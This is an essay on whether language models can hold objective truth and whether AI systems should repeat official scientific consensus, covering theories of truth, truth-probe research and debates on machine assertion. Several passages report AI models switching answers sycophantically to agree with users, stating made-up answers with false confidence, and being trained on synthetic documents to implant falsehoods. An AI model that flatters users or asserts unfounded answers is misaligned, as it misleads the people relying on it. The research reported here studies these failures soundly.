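# Objective truth, scientific consensus and what AI systems may be required to say

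## The two questions and the terms they need

Large language models are computer programs that take in text and produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. People ask these chatbots about medicine, law, history and politics, and the replies usually read like statements of fact. This raises two questions. The first is whether a language model can hold objective truth. A claim is objectively true if it is true because of how things are, regardless of what anyone believes or wants. The second is whether developers or governments should require AI systems to repeat the official scientific consensus. This question is already a matter of legal dispute in the United States.

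The phrase "official scientific consensus" conflates scientific consensus with an official position. Scientific consensus is broad agreement among the researchers competent to judge a claim. An official position is what a government or public body declares on a scientific question, and it may differ from what the researchers think.

### One question, four instructions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Do vaccines cause autism?" AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025), from a group of US organisations, cites nearly three decades of research in which dozens of high-quality studies covering millions of people found no causal link. But since November 2025, the US public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), has said on its page *Autism and Vaccines* that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not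 based on evidence, arguing that studies have not ruled out the possibility that they do. A developer could give the chatbot any of four instructions for handling the question.

| Instruction | A reply that follows it | What would change the correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Say what is true | "No." | Different facts about vaccines and autism |
| Say what most scientists hold | "Researchers in the field broadly agree that they do not." | A change in the researchers' judgement |
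| Say what the health agency holds | "The agency's position is that studies have not ruled it out." | A change in the agency's wording |
| Be neutral | "Some people think so and others do not." | A change in who disagrees with whom |

On present evidence, the true answer and the scientists' answer are the same, but they would differ if the researchers were mistaken. If some ingredient did cause autism in a tiny group of children, and no study had been large enough to detect it, the answer "no" would be false, but a report of what researchers hold would still be accurate. Nothing in the evidence suggests that this is the case. The agency's answer can change without any new discovery, as it did when the CDC edited its website.

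Neutrality is the least definite of the four. A neutrality requirement forbids an AI system from favouring one side of a political or moral dispute. A chatbot could comply by declining to answer, describing who thinks what, or giving each side the same space. On the autism question, equal space produces false balance, which means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. The question is about biology, but politicians argue over it, so someone must first decide whether it counts as a political dispute and the rule applies.

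### How a language model is built

Most of a model's training consists of predicting the next word, and that stage has no obvious place for the developer to insert these instructions. The developer collects an enormous amount of text, including books, web pages and forum threads, and a program splits it into words and fragments of words. The model is in effect a large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it returns a probability for each word that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the word that actually came next, then adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the model predicts well, and it can write whole pages by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it to the text.

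Training penalises a model equally for failing to predict the next word of a true sentence or a false one. The model therefore learns how sentences continue in different contexts. For example, "autism" is a likely word after "vaccines do not cause" in a paediatrics textbook, but its probability changes in a post on an anti-vaccine forum. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording most sources in the training data as "someone claimed x", with the author and date attached. The bare form x would be reserved for direct measurements, computations, proofs, and hypotheses whose probability the system has to estimate. The paper sets out what this relabelling must achieve but leaves the algorithm to later work.

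A model trained only to predict text continues documents. Further training, called post-training, shapes it into something that answers questions. Typically, people write sample replies for the model to imitate, and evaluators compare pairs of its replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then adjusts the model's numbers so that it produces more of the kind of replies evaluators prefer. Bengio and colleagues object that this rewards an output for its effect on the evaluator. Someone who cannot check a medical claim may well prefer the more confident or agreeable reply.

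The system prompt comes last. It is text that the developer, or a company building a product on the model, places before the user's message, such as "Answer medical questions in line with current CDC guidance." It changes the model's output by changing the text the model continues, while the model's numbers stay the same. Users often do not see the system prompt, and the company can rewrite it quickly. Steering is a developer's deliberate shaping of a model's outputs toward an aim, whether by training or by instructions like these. Each of the four instructions about vaccines could be such an aim.

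### What "true" means

Philosophers disagree about what the word "true" contributes to the instruction "say what is true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* traces one answer from Aristotle to Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1912 that a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact and false when there is none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) gives the example of the belief that the opera singer Samuel Ramey sings. The belief joins Ramey to singing, and it is true because the world contains a fact that joins them in the same way. The belief that Ramey dances has the same structure, but it is false if no fact matches it. Correspondence is harder to explain for negative and general claims ("no vaccine causes autism" is both), and philosophers have struggled to give a fully adequate account of it.

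Deflationists think the search for such an account is a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), they hold that a single schema captures everything significant about the notion:

⟨p⟩ is true if, and only if, p.

The claim that vaccines cause autism is true if, and only if, vaccines cause autism. Political history explains why it is true that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela, and the physics of the solar system explains why it is true that the earth revolves around the sun. Deflationists think these explanations have no further element in common. In their view, people need the word "true" to generalise. Someone who trusts Smith completely cannot list every sentence Smith might say, but can state that everything Smith says is true. A rule that AI systems must output only true statements needs the word for the same reason.

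On either account, a claim can be false even if everyone believes it. For the correspondence theorist, believing a claim does not create the fact it would have to match. For the deflationist, the right-hand side of the schema mentions vaccines and autism but not doctors, agencies or majorities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, who has good evidence that snow is green and sincerely asserts it. She is still open to criticism because snow is not green.

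Critics question whether deflationists can explain this dependence on the world. The proposition that snow is white seems to be true because snow is white. But if the schema makes the two halves equivalent, swapping them gives "snow is white because snow is white", which explains nothing. One reply is that "because" does not permit such swaps, even between necessarily equivalent statements. Paul Horwich, a prominent deflationist, accepts without reservation that a true statement is true because something in the world is a certain way.

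Universal error is possible only if we also assume that the facts don't depend on minds. As Kirkham (1998) points out in *The common essence of correspondence theories*, a person could hold that truth is correspondence with facts and also that the facts depend on minds. Hardly anyone would say that the facts about vaccines and autism do. Some philosophers tie truth to inquiry. Charles Peirce tied it to the point where inquiry would end, and Hilary Putnam to what people would be justified in believing under ideal conditions. These views bring truth closer to agreement, but the agreement is idealised, and today's consensus could still fall short of it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*), 51% accepted or leaned toward a correspondence view of truth, 25% toward a deflationary view and 10% toward an epistemic view, the category that roughly fits Peirce and Putnam.

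### Four ways a model might hold truth

"The model holds objective truth" can be read in four ways. The least demanding reading is that the model's outputs are mostly true. A good almanac holds truth in this sense. How well a model meets this standard depends on what people ask it, since the same model may be reliable on school chemistry and poor on last month's case law.

Another reading is that the model's internal states distinguish true from false. As a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. If these lists differ in some regular way between true and false sentences, a researcher may be able to detect the difference, possibly even when the model's output is false. The researcher would still have to show that the difference concerns truth, because true sentences also tend to be ones that most people accept.

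Or one might mean that the model believes or knows things. A pattern that an outsider can read seems to count as a belief only if it also functions as the model's own view of how things are, for instance by guiding what the model infers. Knowledge requires something further, and philosophers have not settled what. In a PhilPeople survey, only 24% of respondents favoured the textbook analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, while 32% preferred another analysis and 31% thought that knowledge has no analysis.

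Finally, the model might track truth, meaning that it asserts a claim because the claim is true and would change its answer if the facts were different. A weathervane rusted in place pointing west is correct whenever the wind is from the west, but it doesn't track the wind. A chatbot that now answers "No" when asked whether vaccines cause autism might well have answered "Yes" if they did, because studies would have found the effect, doctors would have written about it, and the training text would have been different. But any of these steps can fail. If a system prompt orders the model to repeat an agency's position, the output follows the agency whatever the facts are.

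Tracking truth in this sense does not require a system to be infallible. Bengio and colleagues make a similar allowance in defining "honest" as calibrated, fair and non-strategic (calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims prove true). A system can meet this definition and still be mistaken because it has too little data or bad starting assumptions.

Which reading matters depends on the purpose. A regulator can inspect outputs fairly easily, so a legal duty would most naturally apply to them. Someone who asks a model a question nobody has checked is relying on it to track the truth.

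### Kinds of claim

The example so far has been an empirical claim, which observation can support or undermine. In mathematics, a proof settles that there are infinitely many prime numbers, whatever a poll of mathematicians might show. But the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of points on a line. Of the 478 philosophers who answered a PhilPeople question about whether the hypothesis has a determinate truth-value, 38% leaned toward yes and 29% toward no.

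"It is wrong to lie to a patient" is a moral claim, and philosophers have long disputed whether such claims can be objectively true. Moral realists think that at least some moral claims are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) compares the claim that Nigel has an obligation to keep his promise with the claim that Nyx is a black cat. For the realist, both purport to report a fact, and both are true if things are as claimed. Many realists add that moral facts do not depend on opinion. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, compares agreeing that an action is right with agreeing that a bomb is safe, since agreement does not make the action right or the bomb safe. Some object that people disagree endlessly about morals. Realists reply that people disagree about ordinary facts too. They argue that many moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts, or from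 interest and emotion distorting someone's judgement.

Anti-realists reject objective moral truth, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* divides them into three camps. Noncognitivists think moral judgements do not try to state truths; for A. J. Ayer, "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. Error theorists think moral judgements do try to state truths but are never true, which is how an atheist regards the statement that God loves you. Non-objectivists accept moral facts but think they depend on us, much as a diamond's price does. If everyone thought a diamond was worth more than $1,000, it would be, but everyone could be mistaken about whether it is carbon. One of the main anti-realist arguments is about whether moral views track moral facts: upbringing and culture, and in Sharon Street's version natural selection,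 explain why people hold the moral views they do, whether or not there are any moral facts. Realists answer that evolution presumably also shaped the abilities people use in abstract physics, and that this alone is no reason to distrust physics.

Among philosophers surveyed by PhilPeople, 62% leaned toward moral realism and 26% toward anti-realism, which is far from a consensus. The choice between these views affects what the instruction "say what is true" could mean. For a realist, the instruction applies to moral questions as it does to any others, and a developer can get the answers wrong, while a noncognitivist would deny that it applies straightforwardly to moral questions. Michael Lynch, a pluralist about truth, would say that truth consists in matching the world for claims about material objects and in something closer to warranted assertion for moral claims.

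Mixed claims have an empirical part and a moral part, and many of the questions people argue about involve such claims. One example is "this vaccine should be mandatory". Researchers can establish how much the vaccine reduces transmission, how often it causes serious side effects and how many people would take it voluntarily. Concluding that it should be mandatory also requires a moral premise, perhaps that the state may override a person's choice about their own body when doing so prevents a certain amount of harm to others. Two epidemiologists can agree on every figure and still disagree about that premise.

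The gap remains even if moral realism is true. If there is an objective fact about when the state may compel vaccination, expertise in measuring transmission does not by itself make anyone an expert on that fact. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that one can sensibly ask whether a thing is good, whatever natural properties it has. His critics point out that people could once sensibly ask whether water is H2O, even though it is, so being able to ask the question does not prove that goodness is distinct from a natural property. But a realist who identifies goodness with a natural property still has to defend that claim with a philosophical argument, which no vaccine trial could supply.

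Scientific consensus can still matter a great deal to a moral argument. If trials show that a vaccine protects the recipient but does not stop transmission, even people who think compulsion is justified to protect others from infection should drop that argument for mandating it. But when the trials favour the vaccine, a chatbot that answers "Yes, scientists agree that it should be mandatory" has added the moral premise itself and attributed it to the scientists.

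## What models represent internally about true and false

One line in a system prompt can change a chatbot's reply, so replies alone are weak evidence about whether the underlying model distinguishes true statements from false ones. Researchers therefore examine the activations the model computes as it processes a sentence. Their main tool is the truth probe, a simple classifier trained to sort true statements from false ones using only those activations.

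### How a truth probe works

Researchers begin with statements that are easy to check. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used 1,594 sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They ran each sentence through a model and recorded the activations at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed every word. A model computes its activations in layers, each from the output of the layer before, so researchers also have to choose which layer to record. The study's main model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers, and a recording at any layer is a list of 4,096 numbers.

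Next, the researcher fits a linear classifier to part of the recordings, about 70% in this study. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the recording for one statement, μ is the average recording over the training statements, and w is the list of weights. Training adjusts w so that true statements get high probabilities and false ones get low ones. The weights define what researchers call a truth direction in 4,096-dimensional space. The further a statement's activations lie along this direction, the higher the probability.

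The last step is to test the probe on statements outside its training set, preferably on another topic, because a probe that works only for cities may have picked up something about cities. Most studies report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines this as the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the probe ranks three of the four true-false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe consistently ranks items backwards.

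### Early results and an early failure

Collin Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched for a truth direction without labelling any statement as true or false. They paired each statement with its negation and looked for a direction along which the two statements' probabilities of being true add up to one. This method might work even on questions whose answers nobody knows. But a direction for popular opinion would pass the same test, because if most people accept a statement, most people also reject its negation.

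Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), found that a linear boundary separated labelled true and false statements in a model's internal representations, and that the resulting directions carried over to other topics and sentence structures. The boundary might instead have reflected differences in wording between the true and false statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this by trying to predict truth from the wording alone, and the predictions were close to chance on most of the datasets. In tests that transferred from one dataset to another, a probe of the model's internal representations did substantially better than wording in two cases but not in the other two.

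Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2024) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that earlier classifiers that worked on plain statements failed once "not" was added. Poulis and colleagues reproduced the problem and traced it partly to the choice of layer. Between layers 4 and 10 of their Llama model, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on them, but its AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0. It rated "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. Perhaps the early layers represent whether a city and a country belong together before they process "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both forms.

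### How far one direction reaches

Even with a better choice of layer, probes trained on simpler statements did poorly on more complex ones. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", which require the same knowledge of geography plus a running count. A probe trained on these statements reached 0.82, but one trained on a two-city version, which a model can judge without counting, scored only 0.57 on the five-city version. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

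When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual sentence, the truth direction they found was nearly perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. So a researcher who finds "the" truth direction has found one for a particular prompt, layer and type of task. Adding the question also helped probes trained on arithmetic to judge simple facts. The four models in the study were fairly small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

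In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and tested several kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, events in fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and behaviour that people generally recognise as ethical. A probe trained on any one of these did well on the others, but failed on sycophantic lying, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with an invented biography in which the user claimed relevant expertise and stated a preferred answer. The probes could barely distinguish replies in which the model had switched its answer from those in which it had not (AUROC about 0.55).

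A common direction may still exist. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets together, it performed about as well on each as the best specialised probe. They conclude that models contain truth directions of varying generality, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of them. However, they tested the joint probe only on kinds of lies included in its training data, and they warn that it may miss new kinds.

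They also found a way to predict how well a probe will transfer. The ordinary measure of similarity between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which treats every dimension alike. In these models, the activations vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, so most of the comparison is noise. Ying and colleagues weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activations vary in each direction:

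similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

This measure, the Mahalanobis cosine, accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred from one dataset to another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The result weakens the argument in some earlier papers that nearly perpendicular probes are a sign that models encode several unrelated notions of truth.

Probes trained on ordinary truths seem to fail on sycophantic lies partly because of post-training. They scored 0.74 on these lies in the 70B model before post-training, compared with 0.62 in the chat version.

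The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ying and colleagues mostly used short statements that require little calculation, while Poulis and colleagues increased the number of steps and trained each probe on a single task. Training a probe on many tasks at once might fix some of the failures in counting and arithmetic. It is less likely to help with the hardest statements, because the true and false ones were almost inseparable even in the two-dimensional view that the researchers chose for separating them.

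### Hidden states compared with the model's own output

Many researchers want to probe a model's own answers to catch errors. If activations distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than anything in the output did, the model would contain knowledge that does not show in its output. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported this result in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They averaged the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers over 50 questions, then used the resulting direction to choose among answer options. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common human misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 28.7% to 80.4%.

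The baseline was the probability the model assigned to the words of each answer, which is only one of several scores its output provides. On a set of science questions, the same model's accuracy rose less, from about 46% to 59%. There was no advantage on trivia questions for which a model wrote five candidate answers itself. Using the direction to choose among them gave 35.3% correct, slightly below the 36.0% for the model's default answer. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the format, because the written answers were longer and looser than those used to find the direction.

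Hidden states also do less well against stronger output-based scores. One such score is the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct when shown that answer. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), this score predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84, against 0.58 to 0.72 for a hidden-state probe. How often five other models failed on the same question was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. Much of what such a probe detects may therefore be the question's difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* likewise found that hidden states early in the reasoning add little when comparing answers to different questions once the baseline includes difficulty, though they still help to separate two answers to the same question.

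The text of an answer can also indicate whether it is correct. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) used just ten features of the written answer to match or beat hidden-state probes. The paper then set a task in which the text offers no such clue. An ant moves around a grid, and the candidate answer gives its final position. On long paths, a probe scored only 0.58. On short paths, which the model can partly work out, it scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own output. So hidden states sometimes hold more information about correctness than the output does, but the advantage is modest and depends on the model having partly worked out the answer.

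Results that seem to favour hidden states often compare them with a weaker baseline, the confidence a model states in words. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), forecasts to which the model gave a 93% chance of being correct were right only 70% of the time. A probe had an average calibration error of 0.044, about half the 0.093 for stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar advantage in models trained to reason at length, but notes that the probe is better at estimating the chance of being right than at picking the right answer. These findings are compatible with the negative ones because stated confidence is easy to improve on. In *Knowing Without Naming*, the confidence that models stated on a scale from 0 to 100 predicted errors hardly better than chance.

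In November 2026, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, took up the other weakness, poor transfer between datasets. They suspected that probes learn shortcuts such as the length of an answer. To remove these, they appended the word "True" or "False" to each of the model's answers and trained the probe to detect whether the appended word was appropriate. For a question about the capital of Australia, the labels would be:

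| Model's answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | True | Match |
| Canberra | False | Mismatch |
| Sydney | True | Mismatch |
| Sydney | False | Match |

Right and wrong answers occur equally often under both labels, so neither the answer's style nor the appended word alone predicts the label. Bhandari and colleagues also replaced the linear probe with a small neural network. They trained it on one set of trivia questions and tested it on two others, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on one test set and 0.57 to 0.68 on the other. The new probes beat conventional ones trained on right-or-wrong labels in five of the six comparisons.

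This is good evidence that some signal of correctness carries over from one dataset to another, though the signal is weak compared with the one for the city statements. It does not overturn the negative results, because the main comparisons are between different probes and don't show whether the model's own output probabilities would do as well. The researchers also marked answers automatically by approximate text matching, and *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* warns that such rough marking can create a false signal.

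Probes get near-perfect scores on statements about cities but mediocre scores on a model's own mistakes, which is the sharpest contrast in the results. If a model has learned where Paris is, its activations can reflect the mismatch when a researcher supplies a false sentence about the city's location. When the model itself answers wrongly, it may not have stored the correct answer, so a probe could not find it in the activations.

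### Truth, or something that usually accompanies it

Suppose that a probe sorted true statements from false ones perfectly on every new topic. It would follow that the activations contain information correlated with truth. Whether the model represents truth is a further question, because the people who label the statements rely on the best current knowledge. Nearly every statement they label "true" is also one that experts accept, that reliable sources repeat and that sounds plausible. (Whether such a representation would amount to belief is a separate matter for philosophers.)

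The most modest alternative explanation is that the probe detects what the training text mostly asserts. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe the encoded property as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data" and explain why learning to predict text could produce this encoding. False claims tend to appear together. In a collection of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects one false claim can therefore better predict what comes next.

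Their toy version makes this exact. Each training example contains two facts. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are N possible answers, a model that ignores the first fact can give the correct second answer a probability of only ρ + (1 − ρ)/N. A model that registers whether the first fact was correct can adjust its prediction. As N grows, the saving in prediction error approaches

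H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

which is largest when half the examples are correct. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on such data, and a linear truth direction emerged. But "correct" in this toy world just means the answer that occurs most often with a given subject. If most of the text repeated an error, the same process would put the error on the true side.

The same theory is also consistent with the probe detecting a kind of speaker. A model could lower its prediction error by distinguishing passages that resemble an encyclopaedia from those that resemble a conspiracy forum. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that models also learn a more abstract truth dimension, which emerges more slowly and does not depend on vocabulary.

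In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents that presupposed a falsehood, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Standard truth probes then tended to classify the falsehood as true and the real fact as false, even though only the training text had changed.

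That is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a probe to check a model against the facts. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the model represents truth, since a person who reads 40,000 forged documents may also come to believe a falsehood. Flagrant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, often failed to register as true even when they were the majority view, perhaps because they conflict with so much else in the training data. A more demanding probe, tested on a smaller model, could still pick out most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. The researchers found that this probe relied on features that respond to how normal a text seems, which lends some support to the view that probes detect plausibility.

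Consistency among sources may matter more than their number. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. When the errors were random, the largest model gave the correct solutions 59% of the probability, where 50% would mean no preference. When every error followed one false rule, the preference for correct solutions disappeared in nearly all the designs. A mistaken scientific consensus would resemble the false rule, since textbooks and papers would repeat the same error. These experiments measured outputs, not activations, and results from mathematics in small models may not carry over to medicine in large ones.

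Other evidence suggests that the probe detects more than what some group of speakers would say. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared false claims that the figure would have accepted ("The luminiferous aether transmits light waves") with false claims on the same topics that he would have rejected. The trained models readily asserted the period's errors, but the truth scores of those errors rose by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The direction separating claims accepted in the period from those rejected was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. Still, the period's errors scored 0.43, closer to the middle of the scale than to 0, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track coherence or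 likelihood.

Prompts changed the probe's readings in Slocum and colleagues' experiments but had little effect in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because Slocum and colleagues wrote prompts to convince the model that a claim was true, while Sturgeon and colleagues asked it to play someone who believed the claim. Readings can also change during a conversation. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a fixed probe's reading on a Qwen model moved with whichever answer the model kept after the user's next message, so such a reading may partly reflect commitment to an answer.

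Probes that Ying and colleagues trained on ordinary facts also classified as true the statement that Frodo carried the ring to Mordor, a fictional event. The statement is true of the story, but a probe that detected accepted statements rather than true ones would give the same result. In a separate experiment, adding a general truth direction to a smaller Llama model's activations slightly reduced its preference for correct answers, while adding directions specific to one kind of statement mostly increased it. So researchers may be able to extract a general direction that the model itself makes little use of.

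*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a probe with two outcomes must classify contested claims, and statements about things absent from the training data, as either true or false. A confident score on a disputed question in vaccine policy would therefore not be evidence that the question has a settled answer.

### An experiment that would separate truth from consensus

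The historical role-play experiment comes close to the right test, but it used modern models, whose training text includes both the theory of the aether and its refutation. When a probe scores the aether as doubtful, the score could reflect either the truth or the current consensus. To separate the two, researchers need a model whose training data ends before scientists changed their minds. Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1900 is not enough, because such prompts do not reliably remove later knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes.

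Suitable models now exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several, including TimeCapsuleLLM (trained on text up to 1875), GPT-1900, TypewriterLM (up to 1913) and Talkie (up to 1930). Talkie is among the largest, with 13 billion parameters, and was trained on 260 billion words and word fragments. No one appears to have published a truth-probe study on any of them.

For GPT-1900, the experiment would need four kinds of statement:

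| Example | Accepted in 1900 | True | Score if the probe follows truth | Score if it follows consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron is a metal | Yes | Yes | High | High |
| The aether transmits light waves | Yes | No | Low | High |
| The continents move | No | Yes | High | Low |
| The Sun orbits the Earth | No | No | Low | Low |

The researcher would train the probe on statements like the iron and Sun examples, where truth and consensus agree, and test it on the other two kinds. The statements would also need to match in topic, wording and how often they appear in the model's training text. Otherwise, the probe might succeed or fail because of familiarity.

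The probe would probably give the aether a high score, because a model's only access to the world of 1900 is through what people had written. Cases where evidence against the consensus was already in print are more informative. The aether is one of them, since Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through it in 1887. If the probe gave the aether a lower score than equally accepted claims that later proved correct, the model would be representing more than how many people held each view. Researchers could run the same test on current models by recording probe scores now for claims that most specialists accept, such as unproved mathematical conjectures, and comparing the scores once someone has refuted some of the claims.

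## Whether a model can believe, know or assert

Even a probe that separated truth from consensus would not settle whether the model believes the statements. A doctor who says "Vaccines do not cause autism" normally believes it, claims to know it and is responsible for it if it is wrong. Philosophers disagree about which of these, if any, also applies to a chatbot that outputs the same sentence.

### Indifference to truth

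The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from what he called bullshit. Liars keep track of the truth to hide it, while bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true as long as it makes the right impression. For example, a student who hasn't done the reading might bullshit to sound knowledgeable. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces bullshit in this sense. If ChatGPT has no intentions, they reasoned, then it does not intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its developers designed it to produce convincing, human-like text. ChatGPT will still be right more often than chance, as a good bullshitter would be, because true sentences are often likely continuations.

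Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, objects that this charge has implausible implications. A possible example is an automatic weather station that announces "It is 12 degrees". It has no intentions either, but calling it indifferent to the temperature would be misleading, because the temperature determines what it announces. The other half of the argument depends on what ChatGPT is for, and philosophers have several accounts of what gives an artefact its function. If function depends on what the designers select for, a developer who keeps the versions of a model that answer correctly has made correctness part of the model's function.

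DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that the indifference comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, because evaluators prefer a polished answer to "I don't know" and so teach the model to sound sure. In 2024, a user asked a commercial model for the current time in Tokyo, and the model gave a time to the minute. It withdrew the answer only when the user pointed out that it had no access to real-time data. DeVilling's conclusion that truth has no influence on the reward is roughly right for questions that evaluators can't check, but it is too strong as a general claim, since an evaluator who spots an error will often mark the answer down.

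Developers can also reward accuracy directly. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes rewards that depend on an evaluator's approval from those that depend on an independent check, such as running a program against tests or passing a proof to a proof checker. A program that fails its tests gets no reward, however good it looks, though the tests may be incomplete. Such checks cover only some subjects, so a model could be far from indifferent to truth in arithmetic but nearly indifferent to it on an obscure point of medieval history.

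This makes indifference a matter of degree. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures how far training on human preferences moved the outputs of two Llama models toward indifference, and reports a systematic shift. If one kind of training can increase indifference, another kind can presumably reduce it. DeVilling's remedy, rewarding justified confidence instead of fluency, depends on this being possible.

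Rewarding correct answers would not be enough, however. DeVilling imagines a model that assigns 70% confidence to each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 of them right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But if it words every reply as "The answer is X", its users have no warning that 15 of them are wrong.

### Assertion without a responsible speaker

A different objection concerns what people do when they assert something. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reserves the word "assertion" for speech that passes on knowledge the way people do when they give someone their word. These speakers cooperate with their listeners. They consider what the listener is trying to find out and try to get it right for that person. Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect.

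He argues that language models lack discursive respect, because anyone who shows it within a joint activity is owed it in return, and he maintains that users don't owe it to chatbots. It follows that present-day models can't cooperate in the relevant sense, and so can't assert. The weak point is the claim about what users owe, which anyone who thinks that a model might have moral standing will reject. The claim is also unnecessary for anyone who is sure that models have no attitudes at all, since they can reach the same conclusion without it.

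Defenders of machine assertion reply more practically with the example of an airport computer that announces a gate change in the same words a member of staff would have used. Passengers learn where to go either way, so calling the computer's announcement a "quasi-assertion" may be only a difference in terminology. Almotahari answers that if the announcement works without cooperation, it passes on knowledge differently from the way people do when they talk to each other. He suggests that language models might be indicators rather than informants, like a reliable clock from which people can read the time without being told it.

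Both sides can then agree that people sometimes gain knowledge from a chatbot. The disagreement matters because it affects what the user may rely on. A patient can trust a doctor's answer partly because the doctor has vouched for it and will suffer consequences for carelessness. Someone reading a clock needs other grounds for trusting it, such as knowing that people notice when clocks are wrong. The airport announcement resembles the doctor's answer because the airport vouches for it. A chatbot's developer could vouch for its answers too, but then the developer would be responsible for them rather than the chatbot.

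According to Reynolds, a model's output also differs from human testimony in that it tends to preserve the general pattern of what people have said better than the particulars. The model learns from text that people produced by reporting, citing and correcting each other, and it may reproduce what reference books say about a disease but invent the title of the article it cites. Readers need titles, names and exact quotations to trace a claim back to someone who can answer for it.

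### Replies as make-believe

Others think that a chatbot's replies are not primarily about the world. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, starts from how philosophers treat scientific models and maps. A map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even if a confused tourist uses it in Brussels. He concludes that norms of appropriate use, not each user's intentions, determine what something represents. He then asks what the norms are for a language model.

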